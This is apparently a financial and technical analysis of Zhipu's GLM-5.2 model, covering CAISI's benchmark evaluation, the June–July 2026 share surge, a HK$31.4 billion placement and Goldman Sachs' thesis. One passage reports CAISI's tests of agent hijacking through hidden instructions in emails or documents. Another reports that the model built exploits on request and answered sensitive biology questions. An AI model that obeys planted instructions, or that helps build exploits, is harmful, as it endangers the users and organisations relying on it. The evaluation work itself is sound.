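A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them.

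Unlike a plain average, the method accounts for how hard each question is. But it assigns each model a single level of ability, as if the model were equally good at every kind of task. Some of CAISI's individual scores show that GLM-5.2's abilities were unusually uneven.

| Test (% score) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
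| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench: attacking flaws in Chrome's code engine | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 |

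GLM-5.2 was close to the American models on science questions. Every model scored 95% or more on each of three school mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly distinguish them. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

GLM-5.2's lead over other open models also looks small. CAISI gives full results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on seven tests of software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 was ahead on five of them, but every gap is small enough to be due to chance.

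CAISI published no cost comparison, but it did test whether agents running on GLM-5.2 could be hijacked. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a message or document and the agent follows them, which is a risk for companies that let agents read their email. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. Against attacks that a program kept refining, the model held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. For a bank or ministry choosing an open model, that resistance could matter more than a small difference in leaderboard scores.

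GLM-5.2 did not reliably refuse dangerous requests. It turned down most openly malicious hacking requests, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on the risk because anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals altogether.

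### Why CAISI's results differ from the leaderboards

Artificial Analysis and CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was behind the best American models and probably ahead of other open models, but they differed on the size of both gaps. GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE but was 19 points behind it on PortBench. It beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 45 points on FrontierSWE and lost to it by two points on PortBench.

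The best explanation is probably that CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has never published it. Developers can train on tasks similar to those in popular public tests without ever seeing the answers, but that kind of preparation doesn't help on a private test. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this view of open models in general and treats their benchmark scores as an upper limit on how good they are. Still, PortBench tests only one kind of work, translating programs, and GLM-5.2 may simply be bad at it.

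Token limits may have played a part. CAISI capped the tokens a model could use in each attempt, which is hardest on a model that writes as much as GLM-5.2. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified results are usually lower than other evaluators' and gives token limits as one likely reason. But the caps applied to every model, so they explain low scores better than they explain how the models ranked.

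The results also depended on what was tested. Code Arena ranks models by which web pages people prefer, and a good-looking page is weak evidence that a model can build a working exploit. CAISI gave cybersecurity a prominent place, and it ran the American models on those tests with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get the safeguarded versions, so for some hacking tasks they would have seen a smaller gap than CAISI measured.

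### What "near the frontier" could mean in June 2026

Most estimates put GLM-5.2 about half a year behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and to Opus 4.5 on longer ones, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models. The gap had probably narrowed, and Mowshowitz thought GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier than DeepSeek's R1 had been in January 2025.

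Half a year was a long time in AI by then, though. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were already on sale and were clearly better at hard, unfamiliar programming work. Based on these results, a company that needed the best available model would not have chosen GLM-5.2.

Many customers only need a model that is good enough. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* counts 204 days between the releases of Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2. Interconnects had predicted an "explosion in usage" once open models matched what Opus 4.5 could do inside Anthropic's coding tool, and judged that they now had. On this view, reaching a fixed level of usefulness matters more than catching up with the leading model, so a model six months behind can still take over a great deal of paid work.

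That is good for open models as a group, but Zhipu still had to stay ahead of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, to charge more than they did. Artificial Analysis put Zhipu's lead at seven points, but CAISI found little difference in capability between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost about a ninth as much per task.

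## The share price from 15 June to 9 July 2026: surge, peak and retreat

Zhipu's shares rose from HK$1,097 to HK$2,980 in five trading days, peaking on 22 June. By 7 July they had fallen to HK$1,610. The peak came almost four weeks before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, so investors were judging the model mostly by Zhipu's own tests and the public leaderboards.

| Date | Day's high (HK$) | Close (HK$) | Events |
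|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | | 1,097 | Washington restricts two Anthropic models |
| 15 June | 1,620 | 1,457 | First trading day after GLM-5.2 reached subscribers; JPMorgan's target of HK$1,400 |
| 16 June | | about 1,474 | Zhipu begins releasing the weights |
| 17 June | | 1,660 | Progress on a second listing in Shanghai |
| 18 June | 2,094 | 2,094 | Newly listed AI companies rise in a falling market |
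| 22 June | 2,980 | about 2,434 | Market value passes HK$1 trillion |
| 24 June | | 2,174 | Report that Zhipu may sell new shares |
| 7 July | | 1,610 | Last day of the cornerstone investors' lock-up |
| 8 July | 1,918 | 1,825 | 25.68 million more shares can trade |
| 9 July | 2,222 | 1,888 at 14:19 | Placement of 19.78 million new shares |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes, and the 22 June price is from just before the close. Hong Kong's market was shut on Friday 19 June for a public holiday.

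### The climb, 15 to 18 June

On Monday 15 June the shares rose as much as 48% in the morning and closed 32.8% higher, Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. The close was about 10% below the morning's high.

Part of the rise was a rebound. The shares had closed at HK$1,595 on 29 May, the day of the earlier HK$1,993 record, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). They then lost HK$498 in two weeks. Monday's gain of HK$360 recovered about 72% of that loss, and the shares did not close above their 29 May close until Wednesday.

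The shares moved little on Tuesday, then rose 12.6% on Wednesday and 26.1% on Thursday, when they closed at the day's high. Thursday's rise went against the market. Alibaba, Xiaomi and Baidu each fell more than 2%, according to 中金在线's *智谱飙升超26%收于2094港元创历史新高，市值突破9300亿港元* (2026), while MiniMax gained 12% and the AI chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX gained 21%. Zhipu was now worth HK$934 billion. That was more than SMIC (China's largest chipmaker), nearly three times as much as Baidu and a fifth as much as Tencent, according to *年内暴涨18倍，营收却只7个亿* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

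### The peak on 22 June

Zhipu has 445.8 million shares in issue, so its market value passes HK$1 trillion at a share price of HK$2,243. The shares passed that price on Monday morning, when they rose as much as 42% to HK$2,980, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026).

The peak was almost certainly HK$2,980, although some accounts put it at HK$2,950. A rise from HK$2,094 to HK$2,950 would be 40.9%, not the reported 42%. 证券时报's *不到半年暴涨18倍！智谱市值破10000亿港元！*, published three minutes before the end of normal trading, also gives HK$2,980 as the day's high. At that price the company was worth HK$1.33 trillion, or about US$170 billion.

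The share price soon fell from its peak. The newspaper's news feed had reported HK$2,980 at 9:49, 19 minutes after the market opened. According to 21世纪经济报道's *智谱盘中狂飙超40%，市值破万亿港元，年内已涨超20倍* (2026), the price was HK$2,594 by 10:24, which is 13% below the high. By late afternoon the day's gain had shrunk to 16%, and the company was worth about HK$1.09 trillion. Two days later, its market value closed below HK$1 trillion.

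### Causes that arrived together

GLM-5.2, the American order and JPMorgan's report all reached Hong Kong investors between Friday's close and Monday's trading. One day's price change cannot show how much each contributed, but the following days give some clues.

Of the three, only the model was specific to Zhipu. Subscribers got access to it on Saturday, and Zhipu promised to release the weights openly within days. The shares rose only about 1% on Tuesday 16 June, the date on Zhipu's announcement of the open weights. Investors may have already priced in the release, or the weights may have appeared only after the Hong Kong market closed that day, since most Chinese reports date the open release to 17 June.

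The gains on Wednesday and Thursday could reflect GLM-5.2's test results, news about Zhipu's planned Shanghai listing, or both. According to 钛媒体, investors were wary of Zhipu's own scores until Artificial Analysis and Code Arena published similar results. On 1 June, Zhipu had announced plans to list in Shanghai, hoping to raise up to RMB 15 billion. It cleared the preparatory stage on Wednesday 17 June, and the Shanghai exchange published guidance the same day on how developers of large AI models could use its listing route for companies without profits.

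On 12 June, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its flagship models, according to the stock-data site Simply Wall St. Given the time difference, the order almost certainly came after the Hong Kong market had closed for the weekend. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the next day, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 within 24 hours of the order. Foreign developers who had lost the best coding model could subscribe to a Chinese one for about a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans.

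*Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) described this as the main thing investors were buying, "a geopolitical opening that a foreign government handed Zhipu by accident". That is a plausible explanation of the mood, but it says less about the company's prospects. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained available, and both scored higher than GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. Zhipu earned most of its revenue in China, where Anthropic had not offered its coding product even before the order. Another order could also close the opening. The order may have mattered more as a warning that a government can switch off a model, which companies do not have to worry about if they build their software on one they can download.

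JPMorgan's price target can explain only the start of the surge. The bank raised its target for Zhipu to HK$1,400 and cut its rating on MiniMax to neutral, a move that Particle.news' *Zhipu Soars After JPMorgan Upgrade and Open-Source GLM-5.2* credits with setting off heavy buying. The target was 28% above Friday's close, but the shares closed above it on Monday. Investors who paid HK$1,457, let alone HK$2,980, must have been relying on something other than JPMorgan's estimate. The MiniMax cut may have had more effect than the target, because Zhipu and MiniMax were the only two companies listed in Hong Kong that did little except develop large models, and JPMorgan now preferred Zhipu.

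MiniMax also offers a rough comparison. It had no part in GLM-5.2's success and had just lost JPMorgan's support, but it stood to gain from the American order, Shanghai's new guidance and any general enthusiasm for Chinese AI. On 18 June it rose about half as much as Zhipu. 财联社's *港股人工智能表现居前 智谱盘中涨超40%市值破万亿港元* (2026) reported Zhipu up 15.8% and MiniMax up 13.8% at one point on the morning of 22 June, after Zhipu had fallen back from its peak. MiniMax therefore shared almost all of the gain Zhipu still had for the day at that point.

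These single readings suggest that the last part of the surge had little to do with GLM-5.2's capabilities, but both shares were very volatile, and some of MiniMax's rise may have been a response to Zhipu's. The only new item over the holiday weekend was an exchange on the social network X. Elon Musk guessed that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, replied that it "won't take that long". Tang had an obvious interest in saying so, and his reply contained no new information about Zhipu's business.

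### JPMorgan's second increase

On 22 June, JPMorgan raised its target price again, to HK$1,800. 中金在线's *小摩：重申智谱(02513)“增持”评级 目标价上调至1800港元* (2026) reported the increase at 11:26, well after the peak, although the bank's clients may have seen it earlier. JPMorgan was recommending the stock even though its new target was about a quarter below the market price.

JPMorgan's report made a more specific case for Zhipu's pricing power than the bank's earlier reports had. Zhipu had charged a lower rate for some use of GLM-5.1, but it charged the higher rate for all use of GLM-5.2. JPMorgan calculated that this raised the average price by 13%. Artificial Analysis had found Zhipu's prices about the same, which is consistent with JPMorgan's figure if the higher rate didn't change. GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5 and improved mainly through further training, so JPMorgan expected each token to cost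 about as much to produce as before.

If so, the whole increase is gross profit. In 2025, Zhipu's API business kept 18.9% of its revenue after direct costs, so RMB 100 of sales cost RMB 81.1 to serve. At a 13% higher price, the same tokens bring in RMB 113 at the same cost:

$$\frac{113 - 81.1}{113} \approx 28\%$$

That would be a large improvement, but the margin would still be much lower than Zhipu earned on installations. It also assumes that customers will not reduce their usage.

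JPMorgan accepted that ordinary AI work would keep getting cheaper as DeepSeek pushed prices down. But it thought customers would still pay extra for work that AI had only recently become able to do, where a better model finishes more tasks and needs fewer retries. Zhipu's managers had drawn much the same distinction in March. JPMorgan treated GLM-5.2 as a test of this idea and listed risks to it, including the next models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose next model was Kimi K3.

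The HK$1,800 target still depended on profits in 2030. JPMorgan's April target of HK$950 was based on an adjusted profit of RMB 20.4 billion in 2030. If the bank kept the same multiple, discount rate and exchange rate, HK$1,800 would require about RMB 39 billion. A 13% price rise alone would not come close to doubling profit, so the bank must also have expected much higher sales.

### How many shares could trade

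In June, Zhipu's free float was still about 17.4 million shares, or 3.9% of the company. In Caixin's Chinese edition, *智谱IPO禁售期满反升13% 如何看待港股解禁潮？* (2026) gives 2.67%, or about 11.7 million shares. That figure matches the float from the original offer of 37.4 million shares, before the banks added 5.6 million in February.

Stock-data services can greatly understate turnover. On 18 June, investors traded 4.92 million Zhipu shares, and 中金在线 reported a turnover rate of 2.22%, based on all 221 million shares of the Hong Kong class. Knowledge Atlas Technology said in February that about 178 million of those belonged to pre-listing investors, who could not sell until January 2027. As a share of the real free float, turnover that day was 28%.

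Mainland investors became a new source of demand after Zhipu joined Stock Connect, the system through which they buy Hong Kong shares, on 8 June. Their net purchases were HK$2.29 billion on 15 June, HK$824 million on 16 June and HK$839 million on 17 June. At each day's closing price, these purchases total about 2.6 million shares, or 15% of the free float, though the figures don't establish why investors bought.

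The effect on the price depends on how willing the existing holders are to sell. Suppose that for every 1% the price rises, they give up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of 1% of the free float. If new buyers want $Q$ shares and the free float is $F$, the price has to rise by roughly

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{Q}{F}$$

On 15 June, mainland investors bought a net total of about 1.57 million shares, or 9.1% of the free float. If $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, that alone would have raised the price by about 18%. If all 445.8 million shares had been free to trade, the same purchases would have raised it by only 0.7%. The true $\varepsilon$ is unknown, so the 18% is only an illustration. Whatever its value, the small float made a given order move the price about 26 times as far as it would have if all the shares had been free to trade.

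On 18 June, investors traded HK$9.3 billion of Zhipu shares, many of them probably more than once, and the company's market value rose by HK$194 billion. Most of that paper gain went to shareholders who were not allowed to sell.

HSBC warned at the time that the scarcity premium could fade once more shares were able to trade, according to 钛媒体. On 26 June, Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether investors were paying for a real shift in technology or for "thin-float capital-market fever". These explanations can both be true. The news gave investors a reason to buy, which a small free float alone does not, and the shortage of shares made the price move much further than it otherwise would have. The same small float had helped the price fall 45% from its high before GLM-5.2 came out.

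### A trillion dollars against sales

HK$1 trillion was about RMB 870 billion in June, and Zhipu's 2025 revenue was RMB 724 million:

$$\frac{870{,}000}{724.3} \approx 1{,}200$$

Investors were therefore paying HK$1,200 for each dollar of last year's sales. Forecasts are a fairer basis for valuing a company whose sales were growing so fast. The Chinese broker Guolian Minsheng expected revenue of RMB 2.9 billion in 2026, RMB 7.5 billion in 2027 and RMB 20.6 billion in 2028, according to GMT8 Press' *Guolian Securities* (2026). The broker put Zhipu's value at 220 times expected 2026 sales and still recommended the stock.

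Guolian Minsheng calculated that multiple from the closing price on 17 June, when the company was worth HK$740 billion, although the multiple is often quoted beside the trillion-dollar valuation. The same forecasts give larger multiples at the higher prices of 22 June.

| Share price (HK$) | Market value (HK$ billion) | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Multiple of expected 2026 revenue | Multiple of expected 2028 revenue |
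|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,660 (close on 17 June) | 740 | 890 | 220 | 31 |
| 2,243 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 300 | 42 |
| 2,980 (peak on 22 June) | 1,329 | 1,600 | 400 | 56 |

The HK$1 trillion valuation is high even relative to forecast revenue for 2028. If Zhipu meets that forecast of RMB 20.6 billion, 28 times its 2025 revenue, and investors value it at ten times sales, which would be generous for most companies, it would be worth about HK$237 billion. Someone who bought at HK$1 trillion would have lost about three-quarters of their investment.

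Supporters had to look further ahead to justify the valuation. At HK$1 trillion, Zhipu would be valued at about nine times the RMB 98.8 billion in revenue that JPMorgan forecast in the spring for 2030. Buying at that valuation was not absurd for an investor who believed the forecast, but it meant paying in 2026 for revenue 136 times that in the latest accounts.

### The retreat to HK$1,610

On 24 June, Bloomberg reported that Zhipu was considering a sale of new shares worth several billion US dollars, possibly as soon as July. The shares had been up as much as 16% that day. They lost part of that gain after the report and closed at HK$2,174, Dina writes. The small number of shares in circulation had helped to push the price up, and a large sale would add to the supply. The plan also suggested that Zhipu's managers thought this was a good time to sell.

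Most of the fall that followed came before the lock-up ended. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported in its placement announcement that its shares closed at an average of HK$1,702.40 over the five trading days to 8 July. Excluding the known closes of 7 and 8 July, the average for 2, 3 and 6 July works out at about HK$1,692, so the shares had already fallen around 22% since 24 June.

The expiry date had been public since January, but as in early June, investors had good reason to sell ahead of it. At HK$1,610, the cornerstone investors could still sell for nearly 14 times what they had paid, so every other holder had an incentive to sell before they did.

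Press reports that the company had withdrawn a filing for its Shanghai listing may have added to the decline. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) denied the reports on 7 July and complained of "malicious market speculation". Shareholders had approved the listing plan on 22 June, the day the shares peaked. On 7 July the shares closed 46% below their high, but still 47% above their price before GLM-5.2.

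### The lock-up ends and the shares rise

On Wednesday 8 July, the cornerstone investors could sell their 25.68 million shares for the first time. The shares were worth HK$41.3 billion at the previous close. The price fell almost 10% during the day, then climbed to HK$1,918 and closed at HK$1,825, up 13.35%, according to 鲍 in *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*.

The usual explanation is that the big holders promised not to sell. 财新网's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026) reports that the day before, cornerstone investors with nearly 70% of the shares coming out of lock-up had said they meant to keep them for the long term. By far the largest was JSC International Investment Fund, which had put US$179 million into the listing, according to Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026). The fund had state backing, so it may have had reasons other than the share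 price to keep its shares.

These were statements of intent, not a new lock-up. If holders of 70% kept their shares, only about 7.7 million extra shares would reach the market. The free float would grow by 44%, to around 25 million shares, instead of growing to two and a half times its size. (The press figure of 3.2 times again leaves out the shares added in February.) About 95% of Zhipu's shares would still not trade.

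The rebound counts against only the simplest version of the scarcity argument, in which the price had to fall as soon as more shares could trade. Investors who had sold in advance could buy back once the date had passed, and the pledges kept most of the expected supply off the market. JPMorgan had also just raised its price target to HK$2,000, arguing that the market had not fully priced in the potential for growth through open weights.

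Zhipu also held up better than its closest rival, MiniMax. Between 18 June and 8 July, Zhipu's market value fell by about 13%, while MiniMax's fell by roughly 27%, to HK$114 billion. MiniMax's own lock-up was due to end on 9 July and could release as much as 49% of its shares, so some of the difference may reflect a larger threat of selling at MiniMax rather than more confidence in GLM-5.2.

### The HK$31.4 billion placement

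Before trading began on 9 July, with the rebound still under way, Zhipu agreed to place up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each with at least six professional investors. The sale closed on 13 July and raised HK$31.41 billion, or HK$31.37 billion after costs. Linklaters (2026), the company's law firm, called it by far Asia's largest share sale of the year in technology and AI.

Zhipu needed the money. By 30 June it had spent HK$4.59 billion, or more than 93%, of the HK$4.90 billion it had received after costs from its January listing and the extra shares sold in February. It had been spending these proceeds at about HK$800 million a month, so the remaining HK$308 million would have lasted less than two weeks. Zhipu also had income from customers and the cash it held before the listing, so it was not about to run out of money.

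Knowledge Atlas Technology expected to spend the new money by the end of 2027, which works out to about HK$1.8 billion a month, more than twice the earlier rate. It listed research and development first, including computing power and the repayment of related loans. The other purposes were commercial expansion, acquisitions and working capital, and it did not say how much would go to each. In February, JPMorgan had expected Zhipu to need about RMB 10 billion of outside funding over 2026 and 2027. The placement raised about RMB 27 billion, and the company still planned to raise up to RMB 15 billion in Shanghai.

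Tang Jie explained spending on this scale in a letter to staff, quoted by Lei Diwang. He said that for the next two years, Zhipu would put artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can) ahead of making money quickly from applications. This fits poorly with the case for the shares, which depended on revenue rising extremely fast. Tang would answer that better models bring in the revenue. That may be right, but shareholders have to pay for the research before they find out whether it is.

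The terms were good for Zhipu. It sold fewer than half as many shares as it had at and after its listing, and raised more than six times as much money. The price was 13% below Wednesday's close, but only 6.7% below the five-day average. The cost to existing shareholders was small because the new shares made up just 4.25% of the enlarged company. Adding the cash raised to Wednesday's market value and dividing by the new number of shares gives

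$$\frac{445.84 \times 1{,}825 + 19.78 \times 1{,}588}{465.62} \approx \text{HK\$}1{,}815$$

The discount therefore cost them about HK$10 a share, or 0.6%, in exchange for removing most of the worry about funding through 2027.

Demand at the higher prices was apparently limited. 鲍 reports that Zhipu had offered the shares at between HK$1,588 and HK$1,698, so it sold them at the bottom of the range. Selling at the top would have raised another HK$2.2 billion. At HK$1,588, professional investors valued the enlarged company at HK$739 billion, almost exactly its value on 17 June, before the two most frantic days of the surge.

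On 9 July Zhipu's shares rose as much as 21.75% to HK$2,222 before falling back to HK$1,888 by 14:19, according to 东方财富网's *下半年新模型竞赛启动前，智谱授权配售新H股募资* (2026). Iluvatar CoreX announced a placement the same morning, at a 15% discount, and its shares rose too. Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, described quick returns to the market as increasingly common among newly listed Chinese technology companies. Investors were plainly willing to fund the sector, so the favourable response to Zhipu's placement is weaker evidence about Zhipu itself than it might seem.

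The placement also eased the shortage of shares more than the lock-up expiry had. Its 19.78 million shares exceeded the free float in June, and the announcement set out no lock-up for the buyers. Even if every cornerstone investor who had promised to hold did so, about 45 million shares, or 9.6% of the company, could now be traded, up from 17 million a week earlier. On 14 July the shares closed at HK$1,645, 4% above the placement price, but three trading days later they were about 30% below it.

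## Goldman Sachs' argument of July 2026: from cheap models to capable ones

In the week of Zhipu's placement, Ronald Keung's team at Goldman Sachs published a 50-page report arguing that Chinese AI models had begun to compete on intelligence as well as price, and that Zhipu was among the companies best placed to earn money from the change. The team argued that small Chinese models come close to the best American ones, that companies can charge more for better models, and that programmers' use of these models yields data that improves the next version. It forecast that revenue would then grow 25-fold by 2030, and that new licences would bring in money from use that is now free.

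### The date, the phrase and the other Goldman notes

The report was out by 10 July, although one summary dates it to 12 July. Langer (2026) posted long English extracts in *Stor analyse fra Goldman*, on a Danish business site, at 6:11 on the morning of 10 July, and Wallstreetcn summarised the report that evening.

Keung's team described a shift from DeepSeek's moment in 2025, which was about cost efficiency, to "Zhipu's GLM moment" in 2026, which was about model intelligence. On 14 July Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026) shortened this to the "Zhipu moment", and the shorter form stuck. Because it drops the model's name, it sounds like praise for the company, and readers could easily mistake it for advice to buy shares that Goldman had rated only Neutral.

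Until then, the press had mostly treated GLM-5.2 as a repeat of the 2025 "DeepSeek moment". Shen (2026) put the low cost in the headline, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, and CTech's *A ‘mini DeepSeek moment’ for Chinese AI* made the same comparison in early July. Keung's team disagreed with this common view, saying that the important thing about GLM-5.2 was its capability.

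Others at Goldman were writing about Chinese AI for different readers. In *China's GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model Challenges US AI Frontier, Analysts Say*, Durden quotes Rich Privorotsky, head of a Goldman trading desk, as saying in June that China's open models had "quietly caught up". Sheridan had said roughly the opposite at the bank's Hong Kong conference in May.

The note that moved markets that week was a separate one, Louis Mille's "Long China AI Value Chain", which advised clients to buy the whole industry, from electricity and chips to models and applications. 金融界's *高盛首次挑明“做多中国AI”，跟吗？* (2026) gives Mille's main reason: China had about 10% of the world's AI-related market value and 16% of the revenue, but global mutual funds had put only about 1.2% of their money into Chinese technology. Caixin Global's *Business Brief (July 10)* (2026) partly credits the note for a rise of more than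 8% in Shanghai's STAR 50 index on 9 July. Zhipu's shares jumped the same day despite the placement, so some of the rise may have come from Mille's advice to move money out of Korean AI shares rather than from anything Zhipu had done.

### Small models close to the frontier

The leading Chinese open models have between 200 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Keung's team estimated that this is 2–10% of the size of the leading American models, and that the Chinese models use only 3–5% of their parameters for each token. American developers generally keep their parameter counts secret, so the first range depends on a guess about the size of their models. The second is easier to check. LongCat 2.0, a model that the food-delivery company Meituan released on 30 June, uses 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3%. GLM-5.2 uses about 5.4%, slightly above Goldman's range.

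Chinese developers built small models because they could not get enough advanced chips to train big ones. Keung's team thought the developers had made up for their models' small size in coding through careful data selection, reinforcement learning, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. Running costs were also still falling. On 27 June DeepSeek introduced DSpark, a drafting method similar to GLM-5.2's. DSpark made V4 Pro 57–78% faster for each user without changing the model's weights.

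How close these models are to the frontier depends on the test. Goldman relied on Arena, where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them, because it considered this a more objective measure of practical ability than a fixed benchmark. A week later, CAISI reported a much weaker result for GLM-5.2 on its private programming test.

Keung's team also used a more modest description, "good enough" for agent work and some kinds of coding. This description is easier to defend than "near the frontier", but it weakens the contrast with 2025, because people had called DeepSeek's R1 good enough too.

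The team's own forecast casts some doubt on how long small models will remain competitive. It expected Chinese developers to release models of 2–5 trillion parameters in the second half of 2026, about three to seven times the size of GLM-5.2. If developers need models that large to keep up, they will also need more chips and will lose part of their cost advantage.

### What a better model can charge

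Goldman compared models by their blended price, one average for input, cached input and output.

| Group of models | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Leading American models | $4–8 |
| Best Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max) | about $1 |
| Low-end Chinese models, mostly for agents | $0.06–0.20 |

The best Chinese models cost about five times as much as the cheap ones, but only 10–25% of the American price. Goldman estimated their gross margin at 10–20%. *高盛点评Kimi K3* (赵) gives more exact prices from a Goldman note of 18 July: $1.40 for Qwen3.7 Max, $0.90 for GLM-5.2, $0.22 for MiniMax M3 and $0.18 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

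No customer sees a blended price on a bill. GLM-5.2's list prices per million tokens are $1.40 for new input, $0.26 for cached input (text the model has recently processed) and $4.40 for output, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. If output makes up a share $o$ of all tokens, and a share $c$ of the input comes from the cache, the blended price is

$$P = (1-o)\,\bigl[0.26\,c + 1.40\,(1-c)\bigr] + 4.40\,o$$

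With 5% output and 60% of the input cached, $P$ is $0.90, matching Goldman's figure. A customer whose coding agent rereads the same files all day might have 90% of the input cached and pay $0.58. A customer who asks for long answers to new questions, with 20% output and no caching, would pay $2.00. A fivefold gap between two models' blended prices can therefore be much wider or narrower for a particular customer.

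Goldman's numbers suggest that GLM-5.2 has little pricing power in the usual sense of being able to charge well above cost. At a price of $0.90 per million tokens and a margin of 10–20%, it costs $0.72–0.81 to run and earns $0.09–0.18, before training costs. In April, Keung's team had estimated that MiniMax had a 40% margin on its text API. If that still held for M3 at $0.22, MiniMax earned about $0.09 at a quarter of GLM-5.2's price, matching the low end of GLM-5.2's range. Most of GLM-5.2's higher price went on computing power.

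The margin estimate also sits oddly with Zhipu's price rises. If every customer had paid the full 83% increase, and tokens had cost the same to produce, the API business's gross margin would have risen from 18.9% in 2025 to

$$1-\frac{81.1}{183} \approx 56\%$$

Goldman's estimate for July was no higher than the 2025 figure. Perhaps GLM-5 and its successors cost much more to run than earlier models, computing power had become more expensive, or many customers on old subscriptions never paid the full increase. Goldman may also have been too cautious. If it wasn't, Zhipu kept little of the money from its large price increases.

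DeepSeek, the cheapest big developer, also announced that from mid-July it would charge double during Chinese working hours, which would bring V4 Pro to about $0.35 per million tokens. Keung's team put this down to strong demand and a shortage of computing power. The same conditions could explain a price rise at Zhipu, so it is weak evidence that customers were paying for intelligence.

### Intelligence or cost?

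Most customers who publicly explained their choice cited cost. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that the crypto exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. The delivery company DoorDash gave Kimi what its technology chief called "lower-level work". A million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even in August, when Goldman raised its forecasts, its analysts argued that an agent developer would spend $13 a day on leading Chinese models and $52–104 on American ones, according to Wallstreetcn.

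Two days before Langer's post, Wu (2026) had argued in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* that the comparison of quality might be irrelevant. Wu thought China was wearing down the profits of expensive American models with ones cheap enough and good enough for mass use. Goldman described similar customers. Keung's team wrote that companies were moving from "token-maxxing", or treating heavy AI use as a sign of productivity, to asking what they got for the money. These companies used cheaper models for ordinary tasks and kept the best ones for the most valuable work.

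Yet cost alone cannot explain why anyone chose GLM-5.2 when DeepSeek V4 Pro was five times cheaper. A simple calculation shows where a model in the middle can win. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $a$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure costs $f$ in an employee's time before the next try. On average a finished task takes $1/p$ attempts, so it costs

$$\frac{a + (1-p)\,f}{p}$$

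The success rates in the table are invented. Artificial Analysis measured the first two costs per attempt, for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and the third, for an American model, is also invented.

| Cost of a failure | Cheap Chinese model ($0.05, 70% success) | Better Chinese model ($0.46, 80%) | American model ($2.00, 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.29 | $0.70 | $2.44 |
| $5 | $2.21 | $1.83 | $3.24 |
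| $50 | $21.50 | $13.08 | $11.18 |

A cheap model makes sense when failures hardly matter, and the best model is worth its price when failures are very expensive. The better Chinese model makes sense between these extremes, because it is more capable than the cheap one and cheaper than the American one. Goldman's contrast between cheap and capable models is therefore only half true. GLM-5.2's intelligence could attract customers from other Chinese models, while its price attracted them from American ones.

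That middle position is also easy to lose. If the cheap model's success rate rose from 70% to 78%, it would cost $1.47 per finished task in the second row, less than the better model. CAISI had found only small differences between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Zhipu's real lead may have been narrower than the ten points assumed here.

At one point in mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, Gordon reports, and most of the companies behind the leading Chinese models were better known for low prices than for being near the frontier. Semafor reported Goldman's thesis alongside a warning from the fund manager BlackRock that adoption of cheap AI "doesn't necessarily translate into… profitability".

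### Data from real programming work

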